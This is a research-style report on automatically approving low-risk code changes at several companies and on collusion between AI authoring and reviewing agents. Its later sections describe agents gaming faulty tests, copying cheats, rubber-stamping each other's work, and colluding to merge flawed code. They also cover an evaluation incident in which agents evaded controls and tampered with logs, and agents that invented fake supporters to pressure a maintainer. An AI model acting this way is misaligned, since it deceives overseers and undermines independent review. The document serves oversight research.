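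## Automatic approval of low-risk changes

Some large companies already decide in advance which changes may merge without human review, as He and colleagues recommend. Software sorts the changes by risk and approves the safest ones without a person's sign-off, which is called automatic approval. People review the rest.

Adding an agent that only comments on changes may do little to reduce reviewers' workload. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) reports on interviews with 24 people and a survey of 2,590 at a large multinational software company. Those who used AI review found it no easier to keep up with the volume of pull requests. This doesn't prove that AI review fails to help, because the people with the heaviest load may be the ones who turn to it. But an agent that only comments gives people more to read and leaves every change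 waiting for a person, while automatic approval takes some changes out of the queue.

### How Meta's RADAR works

Meta has published one of the most detailed descriptions of such a system. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, explain that the number of pull requests per developer rose 51% in a year, with AI agents responsible for over 80% of the increase. The amount of code in each human-written change roughly doubled, and a shrinking share of changes got a review within 24 hours. Meta built RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) to handle part of the load. In outline, it works like this:

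1. RADAR identifies whether a person or a bot wrote the change and, for a bot, which one.
2. It checks whether the change is eligible. Open-source code, code that needs additional reviews and code subject to Sarbanes-Oxley controls always go to a person.
3. A machine-learning model scores the risk of the change, and the score must fall below a threshold.
4. A language model reads the code. It must place every part of the change in a safe category, find no sign of risk and rate its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher.
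5. Automated tests and other fixed checks must give acceptable results.
6. The change can merge. A bot's change first waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject it.

A change that fails at any stage goes to a human reviewer. At Meta, even the smallest fix to the invoicing program would presumably go to a person because of the Sarbanes-Oxley exclusion.

Eligibility depends heavily on where a change comes from. Some of Meta's bots are scripts that make one mechanical edit in many files. If a script uses no language model, people can approve it once, and its changes then skip the AI review in step 4. RACER, Meta's coding agent, works from runbooks, which are saved prompts for one kind of task, such as removing unused code. RADAR accepts a runbook's changes only if the runbook has caused no production incidents (failures in the live service) in the past 60 days, with few reverts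 and few rejections by people. The runbook must also have merged enough changes to make that record meaningful. Meta caps each runbook's daily volume, with caps ranging from 10 to 2,000 changes.

This record contains only the problems somebody noticed, so a runbook that introduced small rounding errors could keep a clean record for a long time.

The risk score predicts how likely a change is to cause harm, mainly a production incident. Meta expresses its thresholds as percentiles, so P20 means that only the 20% of changes with the lowest scores qualify. These are the typical settings:

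| Source of the change | Risk threshold | AI review of each change |
|---|---|---|
| Script without a language model | None | No |
| RACER runbook with a strong safety record | P50 | Yes |
| Other runbooks and AI bots | P20 | Yes |
| Person | P5 | Yes |

People face the strictest threshold because a person's change could be anything, while a runbook repeats one narrow task. Authors must also have a suitable role or a record of recent changes, and belong to a team that is on call for failures. If a person's change passes, the author can merge it at once and a colleague reviews it afterwards. A change that meets a stricter set of criteria skips the later review as well.

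Organizations inside Meta can set their own thresholds. One of them effectively ignores the risk score for changes made by bots and relies on the language model, although the paper elsewhere lists thresholds of P50 and P20 for the same organization. Ignoring the score leaves one fewer safeguard if the language model misjudges a change.

The language model's safe categories include documentation, formatting, added tests and reorganized code that behaves as before. Signs of risk include bugs, security flaws and large structural changes. Adams and colleagues do not report how often the model is right when it gives a confidence of 8, so that score can't be read as 80% certainty.

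### Testing RADAR's results

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes, up to 25,000 a day, and merged 331,720 of them. Adams and colleagues report that the changes it reviewed had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the rate of production incidents.

Meta chose these changes because they looked safe, so they should have had better outcomes than other changes regardless of who reviewed them. Suppose that software approves simple changes and people review complex ones, and that 1% of the simple changes and 3% of the complex ones are later reverted. The revert rate for automatically approved changes is then a third of the rate for changes people reviewed. But if people would have caught half of the bad simple changes, human review would have kept the rate for simple changes at 0.5%, and automatic approval doubled it.

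Selection could explain even more of the difference in incidents, because Meta trained the risk score to predict them. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the riskiest 10% of changes include 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% include the remaining 40%, so their incident rate is about one thirteenth of the risky group's. Sorting alone would produce that gap before any review, and RADAR usually applies a stricter threshold and several other filters.

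The ratios also use incidents and reverts per change reviewed, but RADAR merged only 62% of the changes it reviewed. Some of the rest may have merged after human review, and others may never have merged. In the least favourable case, where none of the rest merged, the revert rate per merged change would still be only about half that of other changes, instead of a third, and the incident rate only about one thirty-first.

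Adams and colleagues offer one piece of evidence about human review itself. Experts at Meta examined every production incident, and a footnote seems to mean that they judged a human reviewer would have caught none of them. But these experts work for the company and made the judgement afterwards, and the paper doesn't give the number of incidents.

Adams and colleagues also conclude that Meta could relax the risk threshold from P25 to P50 without making the system less safe. RADAR's approval rate reached 60.31% after Meta relaxed the threshold, but the paper does not give the earlier rate. It reports reverts and incidents only for all 535,290 changes together, so readers can't compare them before and after.

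The paper reports that the median time from opening a change to closing it was "over 330%" lower with RADAR than with human review. A reduction can't exceed 100%, and the paper doesn't give the medians needed to work out what the figure means. If changes reviewed by people took 330% longer, or 4.3 times as long, the reduction would be about 77%, and if they took 3.3 times as long, it would be about 70%. The paper also reports a 35% reduction in the median time that changes spent waiting for and undergoing review. Both comparisons are biased in RADAR's favour, because the simple changes it handles usually get through review faster anyway.

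### A fairer comparison

Meta could send a random sample of the changes that have passed all of RADAR's checks for human review before merging. The sample and the remaining changes would differ only in who reviewed them, so Meta could isolate the effect of human review by comparing their reverts, incidents and later bug fixes.

Such an experiment needs many changes because failures are rare. If 0.4% of reviewed changes end in a revert, a company would need about 5,800 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 0.8%. At RADAR's peak volume and current approval rate, Meta could fill the smaller group in about four days by setting aside a tenth of the changes RADAR would have approved. A small company might need a year or more.

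Meta could learn something even from its existing data. When it moved the threshold from P25 to P50, changes between those percentiles became eligible for automatic approval. Comparing their revert rates before and after the move would be much more informative than a comparison with all the changes that RADAR didn't handle. Meta could also compare changes just below and just above a threshold, since their risk is almost the same but only one group is eligible.

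### Vercel's classifier

*58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes an experiment at Vercel, a website hosting company. The repository contains Vercel's marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and dashboards, and gets over 400 pull requests a week. Before the experiment, people had approved over half of the pull requests without comment and 18% in under five minutes.

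Vercel uses one of Google's Gemini models to label each change "high" or "low" risk from the changed lines, title and description. The model must quote evidence from the code and explain its reasoning before it gives the label. Changes that affect logins, payments, security, infrastructure or data integrity should count as high risk and need human review. Two rules override the model. Changes to 100 or more files are always high risk, and changes to files with designated owners always need human review. Each assessment costs about five cents.

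The model's label describes the type of change, and the model can't run code, so a low-risk label doesn't show that the change works. RADAR's language model also looks for bugs before it approves, while Vercel's system approves based on the label. A styling change that hid the "cancel subscription" button would look low-risk whether or not the author meant to hide it.

Vercel introduced the system in three phases. At first the model only recorded its labels, while staff spent about three weeks improving its instructions. Then engineers could see the labels and report mistakes. Finally, low-risk changes could merge without a person's approval, though engineers could still ask for a review.

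During the last phase, 671 low-risk changes merged without human review, and Vercel reverted none of them. Engineers had another 513 low-risk changes reviewed anyway, and Vercel reverted two of those. This comparison is much better than Meta's because both groups were labeled low-risk. But engineers chose which changes to have reviewed, and they may have picked the ones they doubted. The samples are also small enough that, even with no reverts in 671 changes, the true revert rate could still be as high as 0.6%, above the reviewed group's 0.39%. The result therefore rules out a very large increase in defects but not a modest one.

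Vercel had planned to stop the experiment if the repository's overall revert rate tripled from 1.7% to 5.1%. Setting such a limit beforehand is good practice, but this one was loose. If half of all changes skipped review and the revert rate for the other half stayed the same, the rate for the unreviewed half would have had to rise by about seven percentage points to reach the limit.

The 58% in the title is the share of all pull requests that currently skip human review. That share must have been lower during the experiment, because engineers skipped review on 57% of low-risk changes and a person still had to review every high-risk change.

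The strongest argument for Vercel's system may be its effect on riskier changes. The wait for a first review of large, high-risk changes fell from 24.7 hours to 9.0, and each reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over 5. The share of reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. Reviewers probably used some of the time they saved to review more carefully, although the agent also posted a warning on each high-risk change, which may have prompted some of these concerns.

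Only one rollback in the experiment involved a change that had caused an incident. The model had labelled that change high-risk, and a person had approved it. Vercel rightly presents this as a success for the classifier, but it is weak evidence against human reviewers. Every high-risk change needed human approval, so a person would have approved any that caused an incident.

An attacker could also manipulate the model's label through text in a pull request. Vercel removes invisible characters that can hide instructions, never automatically approves changes from first-time contributors and tests the classifier against three kinds of attack. A successful attack would get a high-risk change labelled as low-risk, so Vercel understates the danger when it describes the worst case as one low-risk change getting automatic approval. The rule for files with designated owners would still stop the attack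 if the change included one of those files.

### PyTorch, Cloudflare and Intercom

PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library that began at Meta, has an open-source system called GreenLight that is based on RADAR. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that GreenLight lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from PyTorch's maintainers. RADAR excludes open-source code, so GreenLight extends automatic approval to code that Meta had reserved for human reviewers. Limiting it to maintainers excludes changes from outside contributors, but a maintainer's account may also submit work that an agent wrote.

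Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, built its AI reviewer into the system that runs its automated tests, according to the company's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026). A reviewer there can easily serve as a required check in addition to a person's approval.

Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* reports that Intercom, which makes customer-service software, automatically approves more than 19% of its pull requests. Intercom found that 0.53% of AI-written changes to its backend were reverted, compared with 5.39% of human-written ones. These figures compare changes by who wrote them, not by who reviewed them, and Intercom's developers may give agents the easier tasks. Intercom also noted that all its past outages came from changes a person had approved, which is to be expected if people used to approve every change.

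### Anthropic's Claude Code team

At AI laboratories, the company's own models often write a change, review it and assess its risk. Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes how the team handles these changes.

Before opening a pull request, Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the change in a fresh session. On the pull request, several agents look for bugs and others vote on each finding. A separate security review follows, and unresolved findings from either review block the merge. A classifier then decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change. After that, the team runs the required checks again on the latest shared code, tries the change inside Anthropic and releases it gradually.

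The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, "who can be the author". No second person checks those changes, so the team is deliberately giving up separation of duties. By contrast, Anthropic's customer guide *ai in the pr review loop* tells readers to require a code owner's approval.

paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a blog post about the process, adds that the team never counts an agent's approval as a person's. Changes to billing, to the program that installs updates and to the files that control automated tests always need a person. The team also turns each past incident into a test for its reviewing agents, and keeps a new version of the reviewer only if it scores better. This should stop the agents from missing the same bugs again, but it can't cover bugs that nobody has noticed.

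From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. With an exact doubling and a 40% fall, the team would have reverted 20% more changes in total, which is still impressive for twice the output. But as at the company He and colleagues studied, the revert rate alone doesn't show that human review was unnecessary. Developers may have split their work into smaller changes, and the team fixes some faulty changes with another change instead of reverting them.

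All the reviewing agents run on Claude, so they may miss the same kinds of problems. In paddo's projects, models from other companies found at least one serious bug in 29 of 51 reviews that followed a review by Claude. Those reviews covered only about ten changes, and one change accounted for 12 of the 29. Developers had also altered some of the code between reviews.

More varied tests could make up for some of this. *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) recommends three kinds. An end-to-end test runs the program as a user would. A property test checks that a rule holds for many inputs, such as that a refund always cancels an equal charge. A differential test compares two versions of a program. In the tax example, it would have shown that the tax on the three-line invoice rose from 30 cents to 33. It wouldn't have shown which figure was right, but it would have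 given someone a reason to ask the accountants.

### OpenAI

One team at OpenAI relies more on correcting mistakes quickly than on sorting changes by risk. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how the team built a product for internal use, with Codex writing every line of code. Codex reviews its own changes, requests reviews from other agents and revises until all the agents approve. Human review is optional, and agents often merge their own pull requests. In five months, the team merged about 1,500 pull requests and produced around a million lines of code.

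Few checks can block a merge in this repository. When a test fails intermittently, the team often runs it again later instead of holding up the change. Lopopolo argues that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", but adds that this approach would be irresponsible for a team that produced fewer changes. The product had hundreds of internal users and some outside testers, who could probably tolerate more failures than a bank's customers could.

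Lopopolo gives no revert or incident rates, but does report that Codex copied poor patterns already in the code. The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning these up, then replaced that work with written rules and agents that look for violations and propose fixes. Lopopolo doesn't know whether the code's structure will stay coherent over several years.

OpenAI also uses AI review as a safeguard against its own agents. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, OpenAI argues that it can't assume its code-writing systems are correct or trustworthy, and lists automated review among several ways of monitoring them. According to Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers’ code* (2026), the technology news site The New Stack reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had given an AI this power. OpenAI's reviewer examines every pull request, but that doesn't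 necessarily mean it can block them, and the power to block code would not replace a person's approval.

### What undoing a change can repair

Anthropic and OpenAI both rely on being able to correct mistakes quickly. A team can revert a change, restore the previous version of the program or switch off a new feature. This works well for a page that loads slowly or a button that does nothing, because the harm stops when the old version returns.

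Gradual release also limits how many people a mistake affects. Suppose a company sends 1,000 invoices an hour and notices a fault in a new version after two hours. It will have sent 2,000 wrong invoices if every customer has the new version, but 100 if only 5% do.

Skipping human review of a change saves money if *d* × *H* is less than *R*. Here *R* is the cost of the review, including the delay, *d* is the chance that a person would catch a harmful defect that the automated checks missed, and *H* is the average harm from such a defect, including the cost of cleaning up. If a review costs $50 and a person would catch one such defect in 1,000 changes, skipping it saves money if the average harm is below $50,000. Fast rollback reduces *H*, and better automated checks reduce *d*. The randomized comparison that Meta could run would help estimate *d*.

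Restoring the old code may not undo all the harm a change caused. The 100 customers still have wrong invoices, and the company has to correct each one. If a change deletes data, the company needs a backup to recover it. If a change exposes private data, the company can't undo the exposure. Two of the bugs that paddo's other models caught after Claude had passed the code could have caused lasting harm. One counted a refund twice, and the other let one user read another's files. A developer who adds a backdoor may also use it before anyone reverts the change.

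Changes to software on customers' own devices are also harder to undo, because the company has to get a corrected version onto those devices. If a change breaks the program that installs updates, the correction may never arrive. This may be why the Claude Code team always requires a person to approve changes to that program, and the same reasoning applies to billing. A risk classifier should therefore account for how hard a change would be to undo, as well as how likely it is to fail.

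Undoing a change also gets harder over time, as developers build other changes on top of it. In Anthropic's main repository, which is separate from Claude Code's, the number of changes merged each day rose from about 2,500 in May to more than 30,000 in September. A fault that goes unnoticed there for a week could be followed by 200,000 other changes. Most would have nothing to do with the fault, but someone would have to find the ones that do. That may be difficult if nobody has a complete picture of how the code works, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports is the case on the Claude Code team.

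A team can undo only the mistakes it notices. A crash sets off an alarm within minutes, but an invoice that is one cent too high may go unnoticed until an accountant checks the figures months later.

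## Collusion between authoring and reviewing agents

A one-cent error on an invoice can also be deliberate. A developer could change the invoicing program to round every bill up and send the extra cents to their own account. If a colleague has to approve the change, the developer must either hide the theft from the colleague or ask the colleague to help.

Separation of duties deters misconduct because asking a colleague to collude is risky. The colleague may refuse and report the request, or join in and confess later, and both could lose their jobs.

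Many people take the risk anyway. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, collects cases of people defrauding the organizations they work for. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases that investigators examined between January 2024 and September 2025:

| Number of perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
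| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

ACFE suggests that losses rise partly because people who work together can get around controls more easily. Larger schemes may also need more people. With two perpetrators, the median loss per person was $62,500, not much more than the loss from a lone fraudster. The figures don't measure how well separation of duties deters fraud, because they exclude people who gave up because they had no accomplice.

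People who commit fraud at work run a real risk of being reported and punished. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds studied, and over half of those tips came from employees. Employers fired 68% of the perpetrators. Organizations referred 54% of the cases to law enforcement, and 72% of those referrals led to a conviction.

### Which deterrents apply to agents

An agent has nothing to lose from punishment. Its operator does, but may not know what the agents are doing, and punishment can't deter people from misconduct they don't know about.

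A company can still tell its agents that someone is watching. To test whether this works, researchers give agents coding tasks that they can't complete honestly. For example, an automated test might wrongly expect 1900 to be a leap year, so correct code fails. An agent can pass only by cheating, usually by writing code that returns the wrong answer for that one input.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) analyses 467 attempts in which agents cheated on such tasks. In 97% of them, the agent recognized in its written reasoning that the test contradicted the instructions. In 35%, the agent considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice. For some agents, mentioning an auditor changed the content of their reasoning more than their actions.

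Agents, like people, risk being reported by an accomplice, but the risk depends heavily on the model. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, put 1,260 agents on seven models into teams of three with a shared chat. In a third of the teams, a scripted fourth member admitted to cheating on its own task. Agents on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 told the user about this in 87% to 97% of their final reports. Agents on the other five models did so in at most 20%.

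Ozer and colleagues also told half the teams that a human auditor reviewed the chat. In those teams, 31% of agents reported the cheating, compared with 29% in the others, so telling agents about an auditor made no clear difference.

An agent may stay silent for reasons other than protecting its teammate. GPT-5.6 Sol's agents never opened the message, so they had nothing to report. The instructions also told every agent to work on its own task alone. No agent agreed with the cheater in the chat, and two Claude Opus agents urged it to confess. None of the agents had to review the cheater's code, so the experiment measures only whether agents report what they know without being asked.

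### Forms of collusion

Bad work can get past a reviewing agent in several ways, and each calls for a different response. The reviewer may be lenient with another agent and accept work that a fresh reviewer would reject. Agents may copy a way of cheating from examples they have seen. An author and a reviewer may arrange an approval through messages. An agent may invent people who support its change to pressure the real reviewer. Copies of one model may act alike without communicating.

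Agents are colluding in the everyday sense only if they make an arrangement through messages. But all of these cases are a problem for a company that relies on an approval as an independent check.

### Agents that accept each other's work

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) contains the experiment closest to code review. Two agents each check a short program for bugs and then decide whether to accept the other's check. The rules allow an agent to accept only if it has seen the complete log of the other's work. But a log runs to at least 2,000 characters, and the agents can exchange only a few short messages, so an agent that follows the rules must always reject. Agents earn points for correctly judging whether the other's work was right, and accepting usually earns the most.

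After some rounds, pairs of agents began to accept each other's work based on a summary. Cahyono followed 45 such pairs, 15 for each of three models. Nine pairs openly agreed to do this before they started. One agent proposed, "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". The other 36 pairs started without an open agreement.

Cahyono then changed one condition at a time and measured how often both agents still accepted:

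| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points continue | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Points stop, and the agents know | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each acceptance without the full log costs 10 points | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with an audit message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Points stop, and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

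Pairs that had never earned points always followed the rule. The points therefore started the rule-breaking, but removing them didn't end it. Penalties alone had little effect, and even with an audit message, only GPT-6-Luna's agents mostly stopped breaking the rule.

Some employers rotate staff so that a newcomer will notice what two colleagues have been covering up. Cahyono tried something similar by wiping one agent's memory. When the points were stopped, the wiped agent never accepted work without the full log, but its partner still did so in 56% to 99% of its verdicts. When the points were still available, many pairs soon went back to accepting each other's work. This happened within five rounds in 69 of the 90 runs where the wiped agent ran on a different model from its partner.

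Whether this counts as collusion is debatable. An agent that followed the rule could not accept anything, and Cahyono considers the first lapse a reasonable adaptation. When Cahyono let agents send complete logs and planted faulty work, agents with a history of colluding accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. They had stopped asking for evidence, like colleagues who type "LGTM", but they had not agreed to pass work they knew was bad. Cahyono also selected pairs that had started colluding within ten rounds, so the rates may be too high for agents in general.

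Like the comment counts, review times on public GitHub show no sign that agents are lenient with their own product's work. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found that the first AI review took a median of 4.7 minutes to arrive when a product reviewed its own pull requests and 1.2 minutes when it reviewed another's. Automatic rubber-stamping would likely make same-product reviews faster. However, Copilot is a slow reviewer and does most of the same-product reviews, which probably explains the gap.

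A model can be lenient towards its own work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models missed more risky or incorrect actions when they had produced those actions earlier in the same conversation. Telling a model that it had written the work did not by itself have this effect, so a review in a fresh session should avoid the bias.

### Cheating that spreads by example

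Agents can also pick up cheating from each other's work without any agreement. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. As in the leap-year example, each task had a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy particular tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete.

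In many of the experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check marked code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so it accepted cheats and rejected honest work. Working alone, 7% of agents on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. In teams, 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

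Other OpenAI models and two open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 did not, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

In one experiment, Vaid replaced the automatic check with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too, even though nearly every cheat was labeled "rejected". Rejected pull requests on GitHub also stay readable, so an agent that searches past work for examples could find a cheat there. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop them from spreading.

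Agents may copy cheats for two reasons. The first is that an accepted cheat may look like permission. Adding a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut the share of agents that copied the cheat from 96% to 68%. The second is that the cheat shows agents a method that works. Among agents working alone, a snippet of cheating code with no named author raised the number that cheated from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. Presenting the snippet as a teammate's accepted work made no further difference.

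A warning from an honest agent helped much more before a cheat was accepted than after. With a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record showed a cheat with no label, but 82% did when the cheat was labeled "accepted". This may be a drawback of reviewing changes after they merge, as Meta does with some low-risk ones, because other agents may have copied the code by the time a reviewer objects.

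The effect did not always last. In networks of 256 agents where one planted agent cheated in every round, the share of the others that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When Vaid gave the same networks a second problem, no agents cheated. In another experiment, new agents received only written notes from a predecessor. Those whose predecessor had seen cheating were not much more likely to cheat than those whose predecessor had not (39% against 32%).

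A teammate's words had a weaker effect than its code. In the experiment by Ozer and colleagues, 63% of agents cheated when the scripted teammate stayed silent, 66% when it admitted to cheating, and 56% when it said it had reported the faulty test honestly. Most of the seven models either nearly always cheated or never did, which left little room for influence. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate varied more, from 45% with an honest teammate to 98% with a cheating one.

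Some agents also adopted the teammate's excuse. One told the user it was "Following the team's established practice" when it added its cheat. A reviewer, human or AI, might accept that explanation if nobody had written down the team's actual practice.

### Copies that act alike without communicating

If the authoring and reviewing agents are copies of one model, they already share whatever tendencies its training produced, including any tendency to collude. Neither has to find a willing partner, as an employee planning fraud with a colleague would.

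Suppose one employee in a hundred would go along with a certain fraud. If a company picks an author and a reviewer at random, both will be willing in about one pair in 10,000. Now suppose one model in a hundred tends both to write a fraudulent change and to approve it. If a company picks one model at random for both roles, it has a one in a hundred chance of picking that model, and then both the author and the reviewer will be willing every time. The two agents don't need to exchange a message for this to happen.

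There is good evidence that copies of the same model act alike as authors. Ozer and colleagues found that all 180 GPT-5.6 Sol agents cheated on the leap-year type of task, and that 155 of them had written the wrong answer into their code before the scripted teammate posted anything. None of the 360 agents running on the two Claude models cheated.

A shared instruction can also change many copies at once. Vaid found that 4 of 68 agents cheated when they had no teammate's work to look at. When the instructions added that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. A company that gave all its agents a similar instruction could cause the same problem in every repository.

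Copies of a model that cheat in the same way don't necessarily approve each other's cheating. The AI reviewer that rejected 171 of 172 cheats ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, the same model that readily copied the cheats. This is the most direct evidence on whether a reviewing agent covers for a copy of itself, and it is reassuring. But code written to pass one faulty test is fairly easy to recognize, and the reviewer gained nothing by approving it. Cahyono's agents, which earned points by accepting, behaved differently.

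### Coordination through messages

Agents instructed to collude can get bad code approved. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) describes a simulated board of agents that votes on whether to merge a code change. Each of the 36 scenarios contains a hidden flaw, such as a missing access check or a password in the code. The colluding agents receive a private motive for approving the change and a cover story that sounds like a reasonable engineering trade-off. They got the change approved in 316 of 504 attempts (63%). Without collusion, the board never reached a majority for approval in a pilot.

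*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) describes a similar simulation, in which a complicit reviewer writes a review that looks thorough but raises only cosmetic points. Counting comments would not expose such a reviewer, so the higher comment counts on same-product pull requests can't rule out collusion. But the researchers told these agents to collude, and neither simulation shows how often agents would do so on their own.

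*Colosseum*, by Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), comes closer to testing that, although its tasks did not involve code review. The researchers gave agents working on cooperative tasks a secret channel, and most models showed some tendency to collude without being told to. However, agents often planned in their messages to collude and then acted differently. A company that searches its agents' messages may therefore find more plans to collude than the agents carry out.

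Agents have also coordinated on a large scale without permission. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated the incident with Redwood Research, a safety research group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate, isolated computing environments used a message board that OpenAI had not approved. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat throughout the evaluation. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs.

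The scoring system decided whether work passed, as a reviewer does, but the agents were trying to deceive it. No reviewing agent cooperated with them, so this was not collusion between an author and a reviewer. But the case shows that running two agents in separate environments doesn't guarantee that they work independently.

According to METR's account, reposted by beSpacific (2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and concentrated on one week of activity. METR adds that, apart from exceptions it notes, OpenAI removed no information important to the conclusions.

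### Invented supporters

A single agent can also make it look as though several people want a change approved. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered such a case on 28 July 2026, after its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that agents had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and had created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it.

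Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports a total of 19 unsanctioned actions by two models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI knew of no real-world harm. In October, AISI published a follow-up on why Mythos 5 had attacked the project.

The xz Utils backdoor is a human precedent. A developer discovered it in 2024 in a set of compression tools that many Linux systems use. Someone calling themselves Jia Tan had contributed to the project for about two years. They had become a maintainer after several accounts with little other history complained about slow progress and urged the original maintainer to share control. Many people who studied the case suspect that one person or group ran all these accounts, but nobody has publicly established who was responsible.

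Both cases relied on pressure to persuade a human maintainer. GitHub doesn't count a stranger's approval toward the required number, but a tired volunteer may still give in if several apparent users demand the same change. Agents make this easier because one operator no longer has to write every persona's messages by hand.

Companies face less risk from strangers because they control who gets an account, but supportive comments from one operator's agents can give the same false impression.

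### Test conditions and shared errors

None of these sources describes an authoring agent and a reviewing agent colluding in a company's ordinary code review. Cahyono's pairs and Vaid's AI reviewer actually decided whether to accept another agent's work, as did the simulated merge boards, which were instructed to collude. The other experiments and the two incidents are only indirect evidence about review, because their agents wrote code, attacked systems or tried to influence people.

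The test conditions were also unusual. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute tests models with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. According to Cyber Daily, AISI said that it had set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving no apparent solution, and that this pushed the models towards more transgressive behaviour. AISI had not told the models to avoid manipulating people, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction.

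In many of the experiments, the agents could not succeed within the rules. Vaid's agents and those of Ozer and colleagues could not pass every test honestly, and Cahyono's could not accept anything without breaking a rule. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that agents misbehave mainly when they have no other way to succeed.

But companies set impossible tasks by accident too. At Bashi AI, a required test failed because of the date, whatever the change did. An agent told to get a change merged there would face much the same choice as the agents in these experiments. Companies can reduce the temptation by giving agents an easy way to report a broken test or rule and treating such a report as an acceptable result.

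Ordinary error can also look like collusion. Two agents that misunderstand the same function will both approve the same bug, even if neither is disposed to help the other. In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) had one agent review code and another criticize the review. At first the agents often agreed without enough evidence. After the researchers revised the prompt to ask for explicit disagreement, the system had the best combined score for precision and recall of the methods tested. A problem that responds to one prompt change looks more like careless reviewing than collusion.

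The absence of known cases is only weak evidence that collusion doesn't happen. An approval that results from collusion looks the same on GitHub as any other, and few companies check what their reviewing agents let through. Even fraud committed by people typically lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, according to ACFE's data.

A company could test for collusion by planting the same defects in two settings. In one, the reviewing agent starts a fresh session knowing nothing about the author. In the other, it has its usual memory, the author's messages and the record of past approvals. If the agent misses a defect in both, it probably lacks the ability to find that defect, and another reviewer or a better test may help. If it repeatedly catches defects in the fresh session but approves them in its usual setting, something in that setting is making it lenient. The company could then remove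 the memory, the messages and the past approvals one at a time to find the cause, without having to decide whether the agent intended to collude.
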